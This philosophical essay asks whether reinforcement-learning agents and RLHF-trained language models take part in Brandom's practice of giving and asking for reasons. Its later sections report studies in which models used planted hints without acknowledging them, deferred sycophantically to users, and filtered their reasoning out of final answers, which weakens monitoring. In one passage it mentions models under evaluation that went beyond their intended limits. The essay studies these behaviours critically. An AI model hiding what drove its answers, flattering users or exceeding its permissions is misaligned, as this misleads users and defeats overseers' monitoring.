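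But conformity alone is a weak test. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* describes an experiment in which female fruit flies watched other females choose mates and later preferred males of the same colour. The preference spread and became a local tradition. Yet it seems odd to call it a mistake if a fly chose a male of another colour. The article raises the case as a problem for the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who treats compliance, enforcement and commentary as normative behaviours. Commentary includes telling people that they acted inappropriately, which none of these simulated agents can do.

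In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes argues that reinforcement learning plays a major part in how people acquire norms. In some experiments, people rate faces or pieces of music and then learn whether others agree. Agreement activates the brain's reward system, as food and money do. This is good evidence that reward helps people learn to conform, but weaker evidence that reward would be enough without commentary on behaviour, since the participants had grown up with plenty of it.

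More recent research is also about machines that have to get along with people. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) cites the berry-taboo study alongside work on self-driving cars. Vinitsky and colleagues had already suggested that human drivers and self-driving cars could punish one another by honking. People in such a group could object if a car honked at a driver who had done nothing wrong. The group could then correct misplaced punishment, but this would not show that the cars could do so without people.

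### Brandom's game as an algorithm

Sarkar (2018), in *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI*, tried to connect reinforcement learning directly with Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons. Sarkar starts from A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic), a method that runs many copies of an actor and a critic in parallel. Since everyone in Brandom's game both makes claims and keeps score, Sarkar gives each participant its own actor and critic and pairs participants at random. One participant acts, and the other's critic forecasts the reward.

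Suppose the partner's critic predicts a reward of 0.6 at the last junction, and the delivery robot turns left and receives 1. The error is 0.4, so training makes the left turn more likely. If another partner's critic had correctly predicted 1, the error would have been 0 and the robot's policy would have stayed the same.

The partner therefore affects what the robot learns, but its forecasts don't challenge the robot to justify its actions. The partner can't ask why the robot turned left, and the robot has no claim to defend or withdraw. Sarkar says designers can add commitments and entitlements to suit the application. But these are the main elements of Brandom's game, and it is hard to see why participants without them would count as playing it.

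Sarkar also treats the way one commitment follows from another as structurally equivalent to a policy. In Sarkar's example, signing an employment offer commits a person to waking up at 6 a.m. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is a chain of states and actions, but it contains only the actions that the policy selects. If an employee signs the offer and always sleeps until noon, getting up at six is not part of her policy, so on this translation she isn't committed to it, although on Brandom's account she is and fails to do it every morning.

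Sarkar provides pseudocode but no experiment, and leaves an extension in which agents would predict the consequences of their actions for future work. So the paper gives no evidence that these participants would behave differently from ordinary A3C agents, let alone that they would exchange reasons.

### What a chimpanzee's grunt commits it to

Nelson claims that chimpanzees take on commitments about their rank by giving or withholding pant grunts. This claim is more ambitious because the commitments would arise without a designer. A male who passes a higher-ranking male without grunting signals that he does not submit. Onlookers can take this into account in later dealings with either male. The higher-ranking male can challenge him with a threatening display, and the challenged male may lose access to food and mates or, in rare cases, his life.

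Brandom thinks that animals have commitments only in a derivative sense, because creatures with language attribute commitments to them. Nelson argues that animals could have commitments of their own, because they can acknowledge commitments and attribute them to one another. His evidence that they acknowledge commitments comes partly from apes' gestures. A chimpanzee whose gesture does not get the desired response may try others with related meanings. Orangutans tend to repeat their gestures when the recipient has partly understood them, but to try new ones when the recipient has not understood at all.

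Nelson compares an ape that persists with its gestures to a man who commits himself to joining the army by buying a round of drinks with the "queen's shilling", a recruiter's coin. If his friends don't seem to notice, he can make the commitment explicit by announcing that he will join up in the morning. The comparison is strained, because the ape may persist only because it still wants something, whereas the man acknowledges that he now has to do something whether he wants to or not.

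Nelson cites Eurasian jays, which seem to recognise what their food-sharing partners want, as evidence of the ability to attribute commitments. He considers the objection that no single species has shown all the abilities he needs. He replies that the evidence would still show that each ability is possible without language, so having all of them without it must be possible too. That does not necessarily follow, since abilities that can each occur without language might require language to occur together.

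A further difficulty for Nelson is that chimpanzees settle disputes about rank by fighting. A male who withholds his grunt, fights and wins has the standing he claimed. Ann, by contrast, could not have made it true that the customer was in her office by beating Ben in a fight. Nelson could answer that rank is like a boxing title, which people win by fighting. But spectators can complain that a boxer won unfairly or that the referee made a mistake. Nelson's case would be stronger if other chimpanzees intervened when a high-ranking male attacked one that had grunted properly, because they would then be correcting a misplaced punishment.

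Köster and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Riedl and colleagues that found no third-party punishment in chimpanzees. If bystanders don't punish offences against others, the reaction to a missing grunt looks more like one male defending his position than a group upholding a norm.

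## Whether language models trained on human judgement take part in the practice

Language models can produce the verbal objections that chimpanzees and simulated berry-gatherers can't. If Ann tells a chatbot that the customer is in her office but shares a calendar that lists Leeds, the chatbot can point out the conflict and explain why it matters. RLHF doesn't have to create this ability from nothing, because the model has already learned how people argue from human writing. Philosophers disagree about whether training a model on people's judgements can make it a participant in the practice its arguments come from.

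### How a trained child becomes a trainer

Sellars thought nobody could learn a first language by obeying its rules. In "Language as Thought and as Communication" (1969), he accounts for how those rules come to apply to children by distinguishing rules about what people ought to do from rules about how things ought to be. An example of the second kind is that a clock's chimes ought to strike every quarter of an hour. Chimes can't obey this rule, but it implies that the people in charge of the clock ought, for example, to repair it when the chimes are late.

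Likewise, a child ought to be ready to say "That's red" when she sees something red in good light. This rule applies to her before she can understand it. Her parents do understand it, and it implies that they ought to teach her. They praise and correct her until what she says conforms to the rule, though she isn't yet obeying it. As she learns more language, she comes to understand the rule, criticises her own and other people's speech by it, and may one day teach it to her own children.

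On this account, a beginner doesn't have to treat praise as a reason for anything, because her parents understand the rules on her behalf. But even once her behaviour fits the rules, her training isn't finished until she can hold other people to them, including her parents.

### The same steps in RLHF

| | Child learning to speak | Language model in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges? | Parents and others who know the rules | Raters, and then a reward model that predicts what raters would prefer |
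| What does the correction convey? | Approval or disapproval, and later also reasons | One number for a whole response |
| Can the learner contest it? | Not at first, but later she can | Not during training |
| Does the learner assess others? | Yes, once she is a competent speaker | Only if engineers use the model to grade responses |

The raters are competent speakers, so RLHF is closer to Sellars's account than the delivery robot's training was. However, the reward model produces most of the scores, and it can't explain or defend them as a rater could. A rater may also be applying a rule that doesn't apply to her, such as a company's instruction that its chatbot must not diagnose illnesses, whereas a parent who teaches a child to use "red" is subject to the same rule as the child.

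The scores also leave out the raters' reasons. Suppose ten raters compare two answers to a question about where the customer is. Answer A is "She's in Leeds, according to her calendar", and answer B is "She's in Leeds". Seven raters prefer A. In the usual set-up, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is A's score minus B's. The reward model fits the ten verdicts best when this chance is 0.7, so d is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. If nine raters had preferred A, d would have been about 2.2.

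The score difference of 0.85 doesn't show why the raters chose as they did. The seven may have wanted evidence or just liked the longer answer, and the other three may have been careless or had a good objection, such as that a chatbot shouldn't reveal what is in someone's calendar. Raters who disagreed in Brandom's game would owe one another reasons, but in RLHF their disagreement only makes the difference between the scores smaller.

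Neither a rater's mark nor a parent's "No!" conveys a reason, but a child corrected for calling something red may protest that it really is red, and a good parent will look again. Suppose a rater wrongly believes that a customer is in her office and marks down a model's correct answer that she is not. Training then makes the correct answer less probable, and the model can't dispute the mark. It could object in a later conversation, but ordinary RLHF has no step that returns the objection to the rater, although engineers could add one.

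Engineers sometimes use language models as trainers. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compares pairs of responses according to written principles, and engineers use its verdicts to train a reward model. But on Sellars's account, trainers have an obligation to teach, and other people can criticise them for teaching badly. If a grading model keeps preferring the worse response, engineers will retrain or replace it. It isn't obvious whether they are holding it to an obligation or just repairing a machine.

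### Whether a learner must treat reward as a reason

The philosopher Reto Gubelmann argues that RLHF and similar training bring language models into some norm-governed practices, so that their words have meaning in Wittgenstein's sense of "meaning as use". Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reply that people use language models within such practices, but the models don't take part in them. They think RLHF only looks like giving reasons. A low reward changes a model's parameters, but the model doesn't understand the reward as a reason, can't consider whether to accept it, and isn't responsible for what it produces. On their view, that responsibility belongs to a person who reads the output and relies on it.

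The reward used to train a language model doesn't work as a reason for the model, but a child's first corrections don't work as reasons for her either. No child could enter the practice of justification if she had to understand corrections as reasons before they could help her enter it. What a learner can do after training matters more than whether it understood its training as reasons.

A trained model also receives criticism as part of the text from which it computes its next response, as when Ben types "That's wrong, her calendar says Leeds". Earlier rewards have shaped how it responds to such messages, but if anything is a reason for the model here, it is the calendar. Similarly, we would not say that Ann treats the praise she received at the age of two as a reason to think the customer is in Leeds.

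Floridi and colleagues also say that commitments and responsibility presuppose conscious agency and mental states. That would exclude language models from the practice if they aren't conscious, but Brandom doesn't share the premise. He explains beliefs in terms of commitments, and he accepts that a machine would really be talking if it could pass an unrestricted version of Turing's test.

In *If God Looked Into AIs*, Sambrotta (2023) argues that understanding language requires responsibility. People can hold a model responsible only if they can judge its behaviour as right or wrong and it can learn from its mistakes when they sanction it. RLHF appears to meet both conditions. But Sambrotta thinks we can't hold machines responsible because they can't appreciate a punishment or reward as a punishment or reward, and connects this to worries that they can't suffer or enjoy anything. This is hard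 to reconcile with the article's claim that understanding language requires no special subjective experience. If understanding requires responsibility, and responsibility requires the ability to suffer, then understanding requires experience.

### Borrowed knowledge

Another argument against participation is that language models have no direct experience of the world. Floridi and colleagues compare two ways a person can get from a question to a set of claims. She can consult texts and interpret them, or prompt a language model and interpret its output. People can also draw on their own experience of the world, while the model has only text by people who have had such experience. It can learn that people call snow white, but it has never seen snow. They conclude that language models get around the problem of connecting words to things, rather than solving it, by using words that people have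 already connected.

Mollo and Millière suggest that RLHF might give some of a model's internal states the function of tracking things in the world. This resembles the functionalist argument that reward could give the delivery robot's states a purpose. Floridi and colleagues reply that any such connection to the world would still depend on the human knowledge in the training text.

Relying on others doesn't generally prevent someone from making a claim, though. Ann may never have been to Leeds, and nearly everything she knows about it may come from other people. In Brandom's game, she can repeat their claims on their authority and refer anyone who challenges her to them. Floridi and colleagues could reply that she can also check some things herself, for example by listening at the customer's door. But they deny that cameras or a robot body would give a model this kind of contact with the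 world, because such systems still process digital representations. That makes it difficult to say what an artificial system would need to do to satisfy them.

### Assertions and imitations of them

In *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, Sambrotta (2026) defends and extends another article's argument that chatbots don't make assertions. On this argument, chatbots do offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims when prompted, but they only conform to patterns of good inference without responding to the norms *as* norms. When a child's trainers correct her, they treat her as having taken on a commitment, whereas a language model learns which words tend to follow which. Sambrotta thinks RLHF doesn't fundamentally change this.

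The claim that a language model learns only which words people usually put together describes the first stage of training, next-token prediction, better than it describes RLHF, which rewards whole responses. If people often make a certain mistake in writing, the first stage makes the model more likely to repeat it, while RLHF can make the model less likely to do so if raters notice the mistake. The result is still a set of probabilities for tokens, so the objection that the model has learned only regularities still applies, even though it has learned more than which words people usually put together.

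If chatbots don't assert anything, we need to explain why their outputs are so much like assertions. One suggestion is that a chatbot makes *proxy assertions* on somebody else's behalf, as a spokesperson does. Sambrotta objects that usually no identifiable person or organisation stands behind the content. But sometimes one does. Floridi and colleagues mention a chatbot that misinformed an Air Canada passenger about refunds for bereavement travel. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. Because the chatbot was on the airline's website, the passenger had good reason to take its answer as the airline's.

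The philosophers Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne propose that language models make *proto-assertions*, which puts them in an intermediate position like that of a child starting to speak. This fits well with Sellars's account of a gradual transition from conforming to rules to understanding them. Sambrotta rejects the proposal because it presupposes that models are partly sensitive to norms of inference, whereas he thinks they respond only to statistical norms. Experiments can help here, at least by testing whether a model's conclusions change when the evidence for them changes.

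Sambrotta is more sympathetic to the idea that people who talk to chatbots are engaged in make-believe. People can describe Italy as a boot to explain where a town is, without believing that it is one. In the same way, users can treat an output as if somebody had asserted it and learn something from it. Sambrotta calls such outputs "degenerate speech acts", because they have the form of assertions but there is nobody who could take on the commitments. This explains how chatbots can be useful without being speakers. But a user who relies on a chatbot's answer about a refund isn't obviously pretending, and a defender of this view has to explain why she is pretending with the chatbot but wouldn't be with a human clerk.

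We can look for a model's commitments by seeing what happens when it has to give one up. *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) examines a short answer by Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad treats the answer as a set of commitments and applies two probes. One makes the model use morally loaded vocabulary, and the other stipulates an empirical finding that conflicts with an optimistic premise in its answer. The model remained coherent and could discuss revising its position, but it did not "cleanly own withdrawals". Unlike Ann, who withdrew her claim, a model might write that it would revise a view without clearly giving it up. Muhammad examined only one answer from one model, so the paper can't show how common this is.

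### Standing that others confer

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks no such probe could settle whether a model takes part. On this account, a participant holds a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction them, and they bear the consequences when they lose an entitlement. This is like holding an office, in that a candidate for mayor may have every ability the job requires, but passing a test of those abilities would not put her in office.

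According to Fenoglio, conversations between people and language models are asymmetric in three ways:

- only the human enforces standards of correctness;
- only humans are accountable for what follows from an output;
- an output has a standing in the practice only if a human takes it up.

More capable models don't change this. Some research suggests that models can estimate what they know or describe tendencies they acquired in training, though unreliably. Fenoglio replies that a system could accurately report on itself without anyone being able to hold it to its reports.

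Taken literally, the claim that only the human enforces correctness seems false, since a chatbot can alert Ann that her claim conflicts with the calendar. Fenoglio would say that this counts as a correction only if Ann treats it as one. But if Ann ignores the message and sends a courier to the office, Cal may reasonably criticise her for disregarding good evidence, just as he would if Ben had warned her. This doesn't make the chatbot a participant, because Cal could also criticise her for ignoring a smoke alarm. Unlike the alarm, Ben is entitled to an answer when he challenges Ann.

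A further difficulty is that people already ask chatbots for reasons, tell them they are wrong and expect them to back down. If people confer standing by treating one another as committed, perhaps they have already conferred some on chatbots. Fenoglio regards this treatment as a mistaken projection of features of human practice onto a machine. But if so, treating something as a participant isn't enough to confer standing, and the treatment must also be appropriate. Fossen's example of a ritual that attributes beliefs to bricks illustrates this. Challenging a brick would be inappropriate partly because it can't respond, so abilities seem to matter even if they don't confer standing by themselves.

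Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, uses Brandom's theory to draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that any AI system that can give reasons and ask for them can belong to the space of reasons, however complex its neural network. Critics worry about complexity because someone who relies on a program that nobody can check may be unable to justify claims she bases on it. But people don't inspect Ann's neurons before they accept her reasons. They ask her why she thinks the customer is in Leeds and assess her answer. Marchettoni also thinks this reopens the debate about whether algorithms should be transparent or explainable, since a system that took part in giving and asking for reasons would have to offer reasons that others could assess.

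Inferentialists have another reason to take language models seriously. They explain the content of claims by the relations between them, so a system could learn a good deal about that content from text without first connecting each word to an object. Training on large amounts of writing constantly exposes a model to these relations, which Brandom's parrot has no access to. But Brandom's account involves more than learning how claims are related, because a speaker also takes responsibility for them.

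Whether a model takes part may therefore depend on which part of the account one treats as essential. Someone who emphasises inferential ability can give models a good deal of credit, much more than someone who emphasises accountability would. Brandom requires both, so a follower of his can't settle the matter by considering only one.

### Memory, continuing tasks and consequences

Critics often object that a language model keeps no lasting record of its commitments and suffers no consequences when it fails to meet them. This is largely true of a simple chatbot. The text of a conversation is a record while the conversation lasts, but a new one may begin without it. A model that withdraws a claim today can make the same claim to somebody else tomorrow, with no trace of the withdrawal.

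Floridi and colleagues limit their formal framework to single exchanges. In their example, a well-informed person could say that photosynthesis requires light, carbon dioxide and water. A model's answer that mentions only light and carbon dioxide is sound, because the person could say everything in it, but an answer that adds soil is not. A refusal to answer is always sound because it contains no claims, so a model that refused to answer every challenge would have a perfect record for soundness. Ann, however, would lose her entitlement if she refused to answer Ben. Soundness measures whether a response is reliable, not whether a speaker meets her obligations over time.

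Engineers can give a language model a memory by storing notes and adding the relevant ones to its input later. Suppose such a system runs the delivery desk in Ann's building. On Monday it tells her that the customer will be in her office all week. It records the claim, the calendar entry that supports it, and the fact that Ann has booked a courier for Thursday because of it. On Wednesday Ben reports that the customer has gone to Leeds. The system finds its earlier claim, marks it as withdrawn, tells Ann and asks whether she wants to cancel the courier.

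This system keeps a lasting score, including a record of who has relied on its claims. The objection about memory therefore applies only to some language-model systems. But an ordinary database could also notify everyone who had relied on an entry when it changed. For the record to support Brandom's kind of scorekeeping, the system would have to work out which of its other claims Ben's news undermines, including in cases no programmer anticipated.

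The system's commitments are also recorded in people's memories, not just in the file. If an engineer deletes Monday's entry, Ann can still say, "You told me she would be here all week." On Brandom's account, a person who forgets a promise remains committed to it because others can hold her to it, and the same would apply to the system if it were a participant. It is less clear who or what would be committed. The company might replace the language model on Tuesday and keep the file, or run the same model at a hundred other desks with different files. If the new model has to honour the old one's claims, the commitment may belong to the desk or to the company, just as a new manager has to honour contracts her predecessor signed for the firm.

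The desk system can also face consequences that don't involve suffering. The company at first lets it send couriers without approval, but withdraws this permission after two bad mistakes. Like the villager barred from the festival, the system now has fewer entitlements, whether or not it minds. This weakens Sambrotta's argument that we can't sanction machines because they can't appreciate punishment. A defender can reply that the company has only changed a setting. The loss would look more like a sanction if the system could treat it as a response to its mistakes, for example by offering evidence that it had corrected them and asking for the permission back.

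Fenoglio describes the actions of systems with memory and tools as delegated human agency. People set the systems' objectives, permissions and stopping conditions, and remain responsible even when events move too fast for them to intervene. Fenoglio applies this to a security incident in July 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Models under evaluation pursued a narrow objective in a way nobody had specified and went beyond their intended limits. Fenoglio says that the people in charge temporarily lost control, but that accountability did not pass to the models.

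That seems right about who is responsible for the damage, but it leaves open whether the models had any commitments of their own. If a human clerk had misinformed the Air Canada passenger, the airline might also have been liable, but the clerk would still have made the claim. An employer and an employee can both be responsible for the same act.

But the clerk can also hold the airline to its commitments. If her manager disciplines her unfairly, she can demand a reason, appeal or take the airline to court. The desk system could produce an equally good complaint about losing its permission, but the airline could delete the complaint unread without breaching any recognised obligation. Giving the system a better memory wouldn't change that. For that to change, people would have to accept that they owed the system an answer. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial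 systems such a position.

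## Tests of whether language models respond to reasons

Whether anyone owes a language model an answer is for people to decide, but researchers can measure whether the model's own answers depend on reasons. Philosophers call an agent *reasons-responsive* if it acts or judges differently when the relevant considerations differ, and because they differ. Experiments on language models bear on four abilities connected with this:

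- stating the considerations that actually moved an answer;
- changing an answer for a good argument but keeping it under mere pressure;
- drawing the inferences that "ought" and "may" require;
- keeping, repairing or withdrawing claims as a conversation goes on.

### Whether the stated reasons moved the answer

Many models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before the final answer. It reads like a statement of the model's motivating reasons, but the model may have reached the answer in some other way and written plausible steps to fit it. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer.

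In the usual test, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the outcome made acknowledgement somewhat more common, but the improvement levelled off. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more, the model still mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time. A reward for the final answer is the same whether or not the chain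 of thought mentions the hint, so such training does not directly favour disclosure.

Young then tested 12 models with public weights on 498 questions, using hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Five kinds of hint added text to the question, and each was used in 5,976 runs. Young used two automatic methods to judge whether the model had acknowledged the hint.

| What the hint claimed | Switches to the hinted answer | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to a phrase search and three other models |
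|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A tag marks this answer as the key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude judged that the models acknowledged 69.7 per cent of the hints that changed their answers. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the increase partly to more explicit hints.

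The two methods disagree most about the hint that gives a professor's opinion. The phrase search counted any chain of thought containing words such as "the professor believes" as acknowledging the hint, while Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. Someone who says "The professor thinks it's B, but let's look at the chemistry" and then argues for B from the chemistry has mentioned the professor's opinion without giving it as her reason. Young didn't check either method against human judgements, so the exact rates are less reliable than the finding that models often leave out what influenced their answers.

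Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint. A sixth kind of hint only moved the chosen wrong answer to the top of the list, and models switched to that answer in 186 runs. If any change to a prompt produces about that many switches by chance, then the hint did not cause around 186 of the 650 switches in the "earlier conversation" runs, and the models had no influence to disclose in those cases. Leaving them out would raise the share of switches acknowledged from 35.5 to about 50 per cent.

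*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint that influenced the answer. In one example, a hinted model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that must stay clear, which helped it reach the hinted answer. The hint may explain why the model read the phrase that way, and that reading then supports the answer. People's bias toward items on the right when choosing among identical ones may work the same way. *Thought Branches* (2025) considers the similar possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up without being mentioned. It restarts models from different points in their reasoning to find where the hint influences them.

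### Measuring how much work the reasoning does

Planting hints reveals only the influences that a researcher thought to plant. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) proposes three conditions that apply to any task. The chain of thought should be *sufficient*, meaning that a reader who sees only the chain can predict the answer; *complete*, meaning that the original prompt adds almost nothing to that prediction; and *necessary*, meaning that changing the chain would change the answer.

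To measure completeness, they compare the model's answers with and without direct access to the prompt. Imagine a question with two possible answers, A and B, and a prompt that hints at B. With both the prompt and the chain of thought, the model gives B a probability of 0.9. When the researchers block the answer from drawing directly on the prompt, the probability falls to 0.2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, is then

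0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15.

If the chain had included the hint, the chain alone might have given B a probability of 0.85, and the divergence would have been about 0.01. A large divergence means that something in the prompt affected the answer without going through the stated reasoning.

These measures can rank models differently. In cases where a hint had changed the answer, four leading language models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3 per cent. Measures of how sensitive the answer is to each part of the text also ranked Qwen3-8B higher, but a measure of necessity based on the divergence ranked it lower.

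Jia and colleagues also changed how reinforcement learning updates a model while leaving the rewards as they were. In one version, the answer can't draw directly on the prompt during an update, so learning has to strengthen the route through the chain of thought. In arithmetic, code repair and mathematics tasks, such changes made shortcuts more visible in the reasoning. Although the experiments used fairly small models, they show that a reward function doesn't by itself determine how far a model's answers depend on its stated reasons.

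Models also mention the hint less often in the final answer that a user sees than in the chain of thought. In a keyword search by Young, about 87.5 per cent of the chains mentioned the hint but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a follow-up, points out that monitoring a model's reasoning is less useful if the model systematically filters what passes from its reasoning to its answer.

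On Brandom's account, though, leaving a reason out of an answer is not yet a failure, because nobody challenged these models to give one. A test closer to his account would ask the model afterwards why it chose B and whether the professor's opinion affected its choice.

### Good arguments and mere pressure

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a language model to tell people what they seem to want to hear. Young cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that five AI assistants consistently shifted towards answers users suggested, and Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models were more sycophantic. RLHF may encourage this, because a rater can easily mistake agreement for a good answer.

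But a model that defers isn't always giving in to pressure. A professor's opinion is some evidence, and in Brandom's game a speaker may repeat a claim on somebody else's authority. In Jia and colleagues' arithmetic task, the professor's guess was correct 75 per cent of the time, so a model that multiplies correctly less often than that should follow the guess. If it then presents the result as its own calculation, its fault is that it doesn't mention the guess.

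Appeals to an earlier answer are closer to pure pressure, since they add nothing about the question. The models in Young's study switched answers in about 11 per cent of runs with these appeals, compared with 34 per cent with the professor, and they acknowledged these appeals least often. A model that repeats what it supposedly said before, without acknowledging it, can look committed to that answer when it is only matching a pattern.

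None of Young's hints contained an argument, so the study can't show whether models respond to good ones. A researcher could test this by taking 100 questions that a model has answered wrongly and, in separate conversations, either giving a sound argument for the correct answer or only insisting on it. If the model switches 80 times after the argument and 60 times after mere insistence, the argument accounts for only 20 of the 80 switches. The researcher would also need to give fluent but bad arguments against correct answers, to check whether the model yields to any fluent argument.

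Tests that use only misleading hints can also make models look more open than they are. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent. A model would show this pattern if it mentioned hints mainly when it detected something wrong with them. Its explanations would be least informative about its reasons when it had followed good advice.

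### Inferences with "ought" and "may"

If you must answer a question, you are permitted to answer it. This is logically equivalent to saying that if you are not permitted to answer, you are not obliged to, so anyone who accepts one inference is committed to the other. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that most of the five models they tested did badly on the first inference but tended to accept the second.

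The wording explains part of this. GPT-4o denied that "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health", because it took "can choose to" to suggest that looking after one's health is optional. Many English speakers would agree. The benchmark's phrase for permission was a poor one, and GPT-4o's answer was sensitive to what the phrase normally conveys.

The benchmark has 640 problems of this kind about obligation and permission, and 480 matching problems about certainty and possibility. Without any examples, GPT-4o got 84 per cent of the first set and 94 per cent of the second right. When the prompt included one solved example of each pattern, its score rose to 97 per cent on the first set and fell to 92 per cent on the second. Ozeki and colleagues warn that the improvement may come from matching surface features of the examples.

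Accuracy also depended on what the sentences were about, although logical form alone should determine the answers. On problems about obligation and permission, GPT-4o was right 94 per cent of the time when the sentences fitted common sense, 87 per cent when they contained nonsense words and 72 per cent when they contradicted common sense, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". People make the same kind of error when they accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe.

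Other problems show how a model can accept each step of an argument without recognizing where the steps lead. The models tended to accept the inference from "You may learn to sing" to "You may learn to sing or dance", which is valid in standard deontic logic, the usual formal theory of obligation and permission. They also accepted inferences such as the one from "You may travel to Japan or France" to "You may travel to Japan", which that logic rejects but ordinary speakers find natural. Anyone who accepts both patterns can go from "You may learn to sing" to "You may learn to sing or dance" and then to "You may learn to dance", and can derive any permission from any other in the same way.

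A scorekeeper could point this out and ask the model to give up one of the patterns, but the benchmark presents each inference separately. Brandom borrows the philosopher Gilbert Harman's distinction between relations of implication and practices of inference. Recognising that two claims imply a third is different from deciding what to do on finding that one accepts the two and rejects the third. Ozeki and colleagues test only the recognition. Their models date from 2024, and newer systems might well score higher, but those scores would still not test the decision.

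People usually have to apply everyday norms without anybody stating them. Someone who asks for a mug while serving drinks wants a clean one, but someone who asks while washing up probably wants a dirty one. Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026), in *Where Norms and References Collide*, found that even the strongest models they tested struggled to apply such norms consistently.

People also disagreed about these cases. The researchers showed scenes to 210 participants and kept the 51, out of 120, in which the expected object got the most votes or tied for the most. Even in these, only 31 to 65 per cent of responses, depending on the norm, picked that object alone. A model's "wrong" answer may therefore match the answer of a large minority of people.

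### Keeping and withdrawing commitments

In the exchange Muhammad analyses, Claude Sonnet first wrote that AI companions could give isolated people "genuine comfort" and that an outright ban would be disproportionate. Muhammad then told it to assume that long-term studies had found that they increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. The model replied that this would conflict with its earlier claims, though it never said that its claim about comfort had been false. It also wrote that bans would become easier to defend if the harm was severe and widespread.

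Muhammad takes this as evidence that the model talked about revising its view without giving it up. But the studies were imaginary, and someone asked to suppose that coffee causes blindness can work out what would follow while still believing that coffee is safe. Muhammad also suggests that a human might reasonably have come to support a ban, but giving up the claim about comfort doesn't require supporting one, since a person can think a product is harmful and still think adults should be free to buy it.

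A stronger test would give the model real evidence and look for the effects later in the conversation. If the model responds that it no longer believes companions comfort lonely people, the researcher could change the subject and later ask what to recommend to a lonely friend. If the old claim reappears as a premise in the answer, the withdrawal was only verbal. Counting how often this happens over hundreds of conversations would measure something much closer to what Ann did when she withdrew her claim about the customer and other people could rely on that withdrawal.

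### What an inference is

A talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *"Reasoning" models, philosophy of inference, and artificial epistemic agency*, criticises researchers for treating faithfulness as a pattern of inputs and outputs. They ask whether the chain of thought matches the process behind an answer, but have made little attempt to say what would make that process reasoning. In the philosophical tradition, to infer is to draw a conclusion because of how one construes the evidence. This is close to Boghossian's condition on inference. According to the abstract, this tradition may make inference too intellectual, but engineers have practical reasons to consider the richer notion when they design agents that can better judge their own reliability.

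The criticism of the tests with planted hints is fair. A thermostat with a screen could display "I turned on the heater because it was below 68 degrees", and the report would be faithful even though the thermostat hadn't inferred anything. So faithfulness matters only if something worth reporting happens inside the system.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method that finds, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the internal pattern that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to output that word now or later. Researchers can then read off which words a model is poised to output, and replace one word's pattern with another's.

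Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the model's internal pattern for it is active in between. When researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. In 50 prompts with an unstated middle step like this one, the swap produced the answer matching the new pattern 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5, so in these cases the unstated step helped to produce the answer.

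Other behaviour did not depend on these patterns. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that removing the most active patterns reduced multi-step reasoning to near zero but left fluent speech intact. So a fact affects the model through something it could put into words on some tasks but not others, somewhat as a rat's lever pressing only sometimes depends on what it knows about the food.

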